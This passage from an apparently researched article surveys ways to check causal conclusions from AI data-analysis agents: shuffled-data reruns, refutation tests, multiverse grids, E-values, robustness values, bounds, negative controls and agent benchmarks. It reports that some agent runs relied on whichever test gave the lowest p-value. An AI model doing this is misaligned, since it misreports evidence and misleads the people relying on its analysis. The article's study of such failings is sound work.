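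The agent analysed each real dataset 100 times, with small changes that should not affect a careful analyst. The researchers added irrelevant columns, replaced or swapped column names, or began the question by stating a strong belief in one answer. They then ran the same 100 variations on data with every column shuffled separately.

An agent's conclusion has to pass two checks. The Yes check asks whether the average score on the real data is significantly above 50. The Overlap check compares the scores on real and shuffled data. If f and g are the two distributions of scores, the overlap is

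OVL = ∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx

The overlap is 0 when the distributions are completely separate and 1 when they are identical. The researchers counted an overlap below 0.2 as a pass.

Five datasets, including the red-card data, passed both checks, and five, including the hurricane data, failed both. The eleventh, on student–teacher ratios, passed only the Yes check. Its average score was 55.8, but its overlap was 0.28, so the agent's answers were too similar to its answers on noise. At least one run answered yes for each of the 11 datasets, so someone who ran the agent once could have gotten a yes to any of the questions.

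A dataset can pass both checks even when support for a "yes" answer is weak. One on mortgage lending passed with an average score of 53.5, barely on the "yes" side. When Rewolinski and colleagues replaced the shuffled data with data in which a weak relationship explained 1% of the variation in the outcome, neither the mortgage nor the red-card dataset passed both checks.

The agent sometimes reported a strong relationship even in the shuffled data. In some of these runs it had misunderstood statistical significance, and in others it had tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. Asking for a confidence rating did not help much. A supervising agent read each analysis and estimated how often a rerun would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated with the actual frequency at 0.34 on the real data and only 0.18 on the shuffled data.

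Shuffling removes confounded associations as well as causal effects, so the checks can't distinguish between them. In the job-training data, for example, the trainees earned less than the survey group even though the programme raised earnings. An agent asked whether training lowers earnings could pass both checks by answering no in every run on the shuffled data and yes, wrongly, in every run on the real data.

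### Trying to break a claim

A more demanding approach is to look for the specific test that a claim would fail if it were false. Fa and Culjak argue that researchers who use agents on observational data should publish their best attempt to refute a result alongside it. Such attempts used to take a lot of work, but an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can try to refute one just as easily. They suggest that journals require data and code that reviewers can run, and that journals encourage reviewers to have an agent try to refute the main claim.

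One well-chosen test exposed a bias in Paper H's estimate. The paper studied a randomly assigned treatment, so Gao and Xiao's agents could repeat the random assignment on a computer with no effect built in. The paper's specification should have given these placebo treatments an average estimate of zero, but it gave about four-fifths of the published effect because it had not removed a difference between subgroups that existed before the treatment. When the agents removed that difference, the placebo average went to zero and the estimate for the real treatment fell by about 40%.

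Fa and Culjak's main example of automated refutation is POPPER, which Kexin Huang and colleagues presented in 2025. POPPER designs a series of tests that could contradict a hypothesis and converts each p-value into an e-value, a number whose average is at most 1 if there is no effect. It then multiplies the e-values to combine the evidence. If there is no effect, the chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so deciding after each test whether to continue doesn't produce extra false positives. According to Fa and Culjak, POPPER did about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time.

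POPPER only analyses existing databases, though, and controlling false positives from chance doesn't protect against confounding. Fa and Culjak therefore want agents to design physical experiments that distinguish between competing explanations. Without such an experiment, they would treat an agent's finding as a hypothesis. This is reasonable advice for a company that can randomise its advertising, but it's less useful for questions such as the effect of DACA, where nobody can run the experiment and a government may still have to decide.

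### Objections to multiverse analysis

A grid of alternative analyses can mix good and bad models. In a 2021 article summarised by Balaji and colleagues, Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad argue that most multiverse analyses don't justify treating their alternatives as interchangeable. They warn that an uncurated grid can become an analytic "black hole".

In the earlier recruitment example, adjusting for the recruiter's rating, a collider, produced an estimate of −0.5 when the true effect was zero. Suppose an agent treats that adjustment as optional and combines it with three harmless yes-or-no choices. Of the 16 resulting specifications, the eight that leave out the rating would correctly give an effect of about zero, and the eight that adjust for it would give about −0.5. The result would look contested even though the eight specifications that adjust for the rating are wrong.

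One remedy is to rate the options first and exclude those rated invalid, as Gao and Xiao's system does. But the system keeps some questionable options with a flag, and its ratings come from a language model, which can misjudge an option.

Counting specifications also weights them equally, however credible each one is. In the breakfast grid, suppose the agent adds a fourth adjustment option, the number of siblings, and gets nearly the same estimates as with no adjustment. All four new specifications survive, so the survival rate rises from 58% to 69% (11 of 16), although the agent has learned almost nothing. Merging exact duplicates wouldn't prevent this, because the estimates differ slightly. Steegen et al. suggest averaging the p-values across a grid, but only where all the options seem plausible, so that doesn't solve the problem either.

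An option that nobody proposes is never voted on. Bertran and colleagues classified their agents' choices with a fixed list, and about a third of the 1,120 choices they recovered were not on it. Gao and Xiao reran their whole system with a model from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol. For paper I, the second model never proposed adjusting for a trend that had begun before the treatment, and the survival rate came out at 46% instead of 10%. In every case they observed, leaving out a choice made the paper look more robust. They recommend combining lists from several models, which would help unless all the models overlook the same thing.

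The person or agent who builds the grid must also choose among defensible options. The two models reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. The table shows the survival rates for the other four.

| Paper | Original run | GPT-5.6 Sol | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0% | Method for p-values |
| D (main result) | 78% | 0% | Method for p-values |
| H | 0% | 38% | Method for p-values |
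| I | 10% | 46% | Missing trend adjustment |

The second model judged that paper D had too few treated and untreated units for any p-value to be informative. Neither position is an obvious mistake.

Even the joint test for paper A involved a disputed choice. The paper compares outcomes before and after a policy change, so the agents tested the curve by pretending the change had happened on other dates. With the first set of dates, the curve was not significant (p = 0.09 for the median estimate). The code reviewer then pointed out that the data around most of the false dates included the real change. With dates further from the real change, the p-value was 0.035. The correction was sensible, but another model, GPT-6 Astra, rejected the test because nobody had chosen the real date at random.

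Steegen et al. accept that deciding which options are reasonable is subjective, but argue that presenting a single arbitrary result is much more misleading. This is a good reason to run a grid, but not to report only its survival rate. Besides the 78% for paper D, readers need the list of options, the reasons for rejecting some of them and the method used for p-values to understand how another model could produce 0%.

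## Checking assumptions that the data cannot settle

Two AI models can choose different sets of specifications and still leave out the same confounder. Suppose an agent studies factory records and finds that workers exposed to a solvent are twice as likely as other workers to develop a lung disease. It reruns the analysis 1,000 times with different age bands, exclusions and regression models, and the risk ratio stays close to 2. The records don't show who smokes. If 75% of the exposed workers smoke, compared with 25% of the others, and smoking multiplies the risk by five, the exposed group would have twice the risk even if the solvent were harmless.

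Agreement among the 1,000 estimates is not evidence against this explanation, because none of the specifications could adjust for smoking. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that data alone cannot refute the assumption that omitted variables cause no bias. But an agent can calculate how strong an omitted confounder would have to be to change the conclusion.

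### The E-value

Two numbers describe smoking as a confounder here. It is a = 3 times as common among exposed workers, and it multiplies the risk of disease by b = 5. Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele proved in 2016 that a confounder with these strengths can inflate a risk ratio by a factor of at most

ab / (a + b − 1)

For smoking this is 15/7, or 2.14, which is enough to explain a risk ratio of 2. The E-value is the strength E at which a confounder with a = b = E could just explain the observed risk ratio, RR:

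E² / (2E − 1) = RR

E² − 2RR × E + RR = 0

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

(The other solution is never above 1, so it doesn't describe a confounder that would inflate the ratio.) For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or 3.41. A confounder weaker than 3.41 in one respect can still explain the result if it is stronger in the other, as smoking is, but both strengths must exceed 2. The E-value also describes a worst case, in which every exposed worker has the confounder. If half of the exposed workers and about 15% of the others had it, the same two strengths of 3.41 would produce a risk ratio of only 1.63.

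The analyst inverts a ratio below 1 before calculating its E-value. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes* reports a hazard ratio of 0.85 for patients taking a class of diabetes drugs, which gives an E-value of 1.63. The confidence limit closest to 1 is 0.98, and its E-value is only 1.16, so a fairly weak confounder could make the result insignificant. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of an odds ratio first if at least 15% of people have the outcome. For an outcome that common, an agent that put an odds ratio of 4 straight into the formula would get 7.46 instead of 3.41.

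The main criticism of the E-value is that it contains no information about confounding beyond the risk ratio itself. Two studies with a risk ratio of 2 have the same E-value even if one adjusted for smoking and the other did not. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) explains that a and b describe only the associations left after adjustment for the measured variables, so the two studies differ in how plausible a remaining confounder of that strength is. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, therefore give no cut-off for a large E-value. They also concede that even a large E-value may be weak evidence of causation when several confounders are missing.

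*A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) objects that the E-value gives a threshold when readers need a probability, and proposes calculating the probability that confounding exceeds that threshold. This requires a prior for the strength of confounding, which is still a matter of judgement.

Researchers often report E-values without saying which unmeasured confounders they have in mind. VanderWeele and Mathur discuss a survey of 87 articles that reported E-values. Only 34 named a specific possible confounder, and 33 gave the E-value for the estimate but not for the confidence limit. Researchers may also report E-values mainly when they are large. However, 52 of 69 comparison papers from the same journals apparently did not discuss unmeasured confounding. An agent can add an E-value with one line of code, but it needs knowledge of the subject to name a possible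 confounder such as smoking.

### The robustness value

Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett developed a similar measure for linear regression in 2020. Suppose a missing confounder explains a share p of the variation in the treatment that the measured variables leave unexplained. Suppose it also explains a share p of what the treatment and the measured variables leave unexplained in the outcome. It could reduce the estimate to zero if

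p² / (1 − p) = t² / df

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error and df is the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. The p that solves this equation is the robustness value. With t = 4 and df = 1,000, it is 11.9%. With the same t and df = 100,000, it is only 1.3%. The two estimates are equally significant, but a much weaker confounder could explain the second.

*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes a companion statistic for the extreme case in which the confounder explains all the remaining variation in the outcome. Such a confounder needs to explain only t²/(t² + df) of the remaining variation in the treatment, which is 1.6% in the first example.

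*Long Story Short* (2021) reports robustness values of about 1–2% for an estimate of how demand responds to price. Its income data were imperfect, and it concludes that the missing variation in income could plausibly overturn the result. Analysts often judge whether 2% is a lot by comparing it with the share of variation that a measured variable explains. But *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes no inherent reason to expect bias from measured variables to indicate bias from unmeasured ones.

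The choice of comparison can also change how robust a finding appears. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022) calculates how strong the omitted variables would have to be, relative to the measured ones, to overturn a finding about support for cutting spending on the poor. The answer was about 3% with no limit on how much the omitted variables could affect the outcome, and 54% with a limit.

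### Bounds instead of a single estimate

An agent can also report a range of possible effects. Suppose 40% of job-seekers take a training course and 70% of them find work, compared with 50% of the others. The simple comparison gives an effect of 20 percentage points. But the data don't show how many of the untrained would have found work with training, or how many of the trained would have found it without. Without assumptions about who chose to take the course, each share could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the average effect could be anything from −42 to +58 points. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this type in 1990. For a yes-or-no outcome, they are always 100 points wide and include zero.

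Stronger assumptions narrow the range. If we assume that the two groups' employment rates would differ by at most 10 points under the same conditions, the effect is between 10 and 30 points. If the limit is 20 points, the range includes zero. Readers have to decide which limit is reasonable, but that may be easier than deciding whether 3.41 is a large E-value. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) calls a bound sharp if it is the tightest that the data and assumptions allow. A looser bound is still correct, but it makes the data look less informative than they are.

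### Negative controls

A negative control outcome is one that the treatment cannot affect but the suspected confounder can. Suppose workers exposed to a solvent have more lung disease, and smoking is the suspected confounder. Gum disease can serve as the negative control outcome because smoking causes it and the solvent presumably does not. If exposed workers also have more gum disease, they probably smoke more than the other workers. If they don't, smoking is a less likely explanation for the lung disease. But dust in older buildings could harm the lungs without affecting the gums, so this check would miss it.

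A negative control exposure works the other way round. Workers who handle a harmless liquid in the same old buildings would breathe the same dust, so a high rate of lung disease among them would suggest that the buildings are a cause.

Both checks depend on causal knowledge that isn't in the table. If the solvent does damage gums, the agent will mistake a real effect for confounding. It could also pick a control that no plausible confounder affects, and the analysis would then pass whether or not it was confounded. A small study can pass because it has too little data to detect a difference.

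### A checklist for causal graphs

An agent that infers a graph can vary the settings that earlier sections showed to matter. The table shows the results of six such variations on the near-cancellation data from 2,000 advertising campaigns. The "false graph" is advertising → sales ← profit.

| Step | What it probes | What it cannot reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change PC's significance threshold | Links near the limit of detection | Effects that cancel exactly | False graph at 1%; three undirected lines at 5% |
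| Change the penalty | The same, for scoring methods | Whether the score assumes the right kind of effect and noise | False graph with BIC; three undirected lines with AIC |
| Standardise the variables | Arrows that depend on units | Other errors; PC with correlation tests and linear-Gaussian BIC ignore units anyway | No change |
| Resample the rows | Sampling variation | Bias that every resample shares | PC at 1% gives the false graph in roughly 60% of resamples |
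| Use another family, such as LiNGAM | Dependence on the model class | Assumptions that the families share | A fully directed graph, but unreliable because the noise is Gaussian |
| Allow hidden common causes with FCI | Arrows that a hidden cause could explain | Faithfulness, which FCI also assumes | At 1%, advertising o→ sales ←o profit |

An agent that took a majority vote across the runs would probably report the false graph. The runs at 5% and with AIC are more informative than the majority, because they show that the arrow from profit to sales appears only if the analysis ignores the weak correlation between advertising and profit. If the effects cancelled exactly, even these two runs would usually return the false graph, so the false graph would look robust.

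The agent should report links and directions separately, because a link can hold across settings when its direction does not. It should also state which setting removes an arrow and which assumptions all the runs shared. In this example, the agent could write: "Sales and profit are linked at every setting we tried, but we could not establish the direction. The arrow from profit to sales appears at a 1% threshold and disappears at 5%. The arrow also depends on an assumption we made in every run, that no effects cancel each other out."

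Links that fail a check belong in the report too, since readers will take a missing link to mean there is no direct effect. Combining the arrows that pass into one consensus graph is risky, because that graph may contain a loop or imply independences that no run found.

### Testing discovery without a known answer

*Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2023) changes which variables, or columns, an algorithm is given, whereas the checklist changes the settings or the rows. If the algorithm's assumptions hold and it has enough data, its results about X and Y should be consistent whichever other variables are included. When faithfulness fails, PC can output a graph in which X causes Y from one set of three variables and a graph in which Y causes X from another, even with unlimited data, so at least one of the graphs must be wrong.

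Faller and colleagues turned such contradictions into a score and tested it on 100 simulated datasets, using a relative of LiNGAM that allows hidden causes. After they adjusted for the number of links in the true graph, the score had a correlation of 0.52 with the number of errors in the inferred graph. When they used it to choose between two threshold settings, they got the better graph for 68% of the datasets and the worse one for 28%. The score is therefore useful but fallible, and there is no established cut-off for a bad one. An algorithm can also avoid contradictions by being uninformative, for example by always allowing for a hidden cause behind every link.

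*Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out* (2024) uses graphs learned from subsets of the variables to predict dependences involving variables that the subsets left out. Large prediction errors suggest that the graphs are wrong.

*How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that needs no reruns. Its coherency score is the share of the independence tests run by PC that agree with the graph PC returns. On a public dataset about cars, PC reported no conflicts, but the coherency score was 0.917. A score below 1 means that an assumption failed or a test gave the wrong answer, although the graph could still be correct.

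A perfect score is weaker evidence, because a false graph can also get one. In one of their examples, X affects Y and Y affects Z, each with a weak effect of 0.2, so the correlation between X and Z is about 0.04. With 1,000 observations, PC would miss that correlation about three-quarters of the time. It would then report a false collider at Y, and that graph would be consistent with all its test results. The incorrect advertising graph gets a perfect score for the same reason.

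*Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* (Jahn and Janzing, 2026) checks whether causal claims about pairs of variables are compatible with one another. People often ask language models about causes in this way, one pair at a time. Suppose three variables all have correlations of 0.5 with one another, and a model attributes each correlation entirely to a causal effect: A on B, A on C and B on C. Half of A's effect on C would then go through B, leaving a direct effect of 0.25. Because A affects both B and C, it would add 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 to the 0.5 correlation produced by B's supposed effect on C. The correlation between B and C would therefore be 0.625, not 0.5, unless a hidden confounder happened to cancel the excess.

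When a set of claims requires such extra confounding, Jahn and Janzing count that as evidence against the claims. They scored language models' claims about socioeconomic indicators this way, and models with better general performance tended to get better scores. But a good score does not prove that the claims are true, because wrong claims can also be consistent with each other.

A single unusual event can also expose a wrong graph. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) uses the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Suppose a graph has an arrow from one computer service's delay to another's. During a failure, the first delay reaches a level seen one time in 10, and the second a level seen one time in 10,000. If the second service was working normally and only responding to the first, the chance of such a jump would typically be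 at most about one in 1,000.

Researchers tested the common assumption that reversing the map of which cloud services call which gives the causal graph. In heavy traffic, their tests rejected that graph for almost all the failures they examined, although it did better than random on another test. For a laboratory device whose causal structure is well understood, the tests rejected the graph no more often than chance would predict. The method requires knowing where the failure began, or at least the maximum number of variables in which it began.

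### What an experiment can and cannot settle

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in characteristics that nobody thought to measure. If the factory had chosen at random who handled the solvent, smoking would be about equally common in both groups. That experiment would be unethical, but a company can randomize who receives its marketing.

In the advertising example, the company could raise sales by some means other than advertising and see whether profit changes. An experiment with two groups of about 70 campaigns each, with sales one unit higher in one group, would detect the true effect of sales on profit 80% of the time, even if the two effects of advertising cancelled exactly.

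The experiment must change sales without affecting profit in any other way. A discount would fail this condition because it also reduces the profit on each sale. The campaigns must not affect one another either, as they would if customers drawn to one product stopped buying another. The result applies only to the kinds of campaign and the period in the experiment. Finding no effect does not prove that a direct arrow is absent, because if the company randomised advertising alone, its direct effect on profit could cancel its effect through sales.

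### Whether agents run these checks

There is little evidence on whether agents run any of these checks unasked. The closest evidence comes from Leban and colleagues, who tested whether agents recognise questions that the data cannot answer. When they gave three models ten attempts at the same tasks, the models' point estimates were fairly stable, but the models sometimes changed their decisions about whether to answer.

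There is more evidence on agents told to check. In Girshovitz and colleagues' system, a reviewing agent has to verify that each study plan includes sensitivity analyses, placebo tests and negative controls. In some runs, the system warned that a negative control was missing, or described a result as an association instead of a causal effect. But the evaluation compared the system's designs and estimates with reference answers, and did not measure how well it carried out the checks.

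Two benchmarks test whether agents can use experiments when asked to. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) gave agents small simulated datasets and a limited number of interventions. About 35% of the arrows that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 drew were correct, compared with 67% for the PC algorithm combined with a simple rule for choosing interventions. On a measure that also penalises missing arrows, Sonnet scored 32% with interventions and 36% without them, while PC with its rule scored 43% and random graphs scored 24%. These models are no longer the best available. The benchmark also assumes perfect interventions and no hidden causes, which are the conditions PC needs.

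*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a more realistic task. Each agent could run up to 15 experiments to find out why a simulated production system was failing, and had to recommend a repair and explain the cause. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems whose failures had two independent causes.

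Agents struggled mostly with choosing experiments. When an agent tried a repair that worked, it recommended that repair 95% of the time. A simple program that tested controls in order of their correlation with the outcome repaired almost as many systems as the best agent, though it could not explain the causes well. Poor record-keeping also held some agents back. Agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra see the full history, its success rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%.
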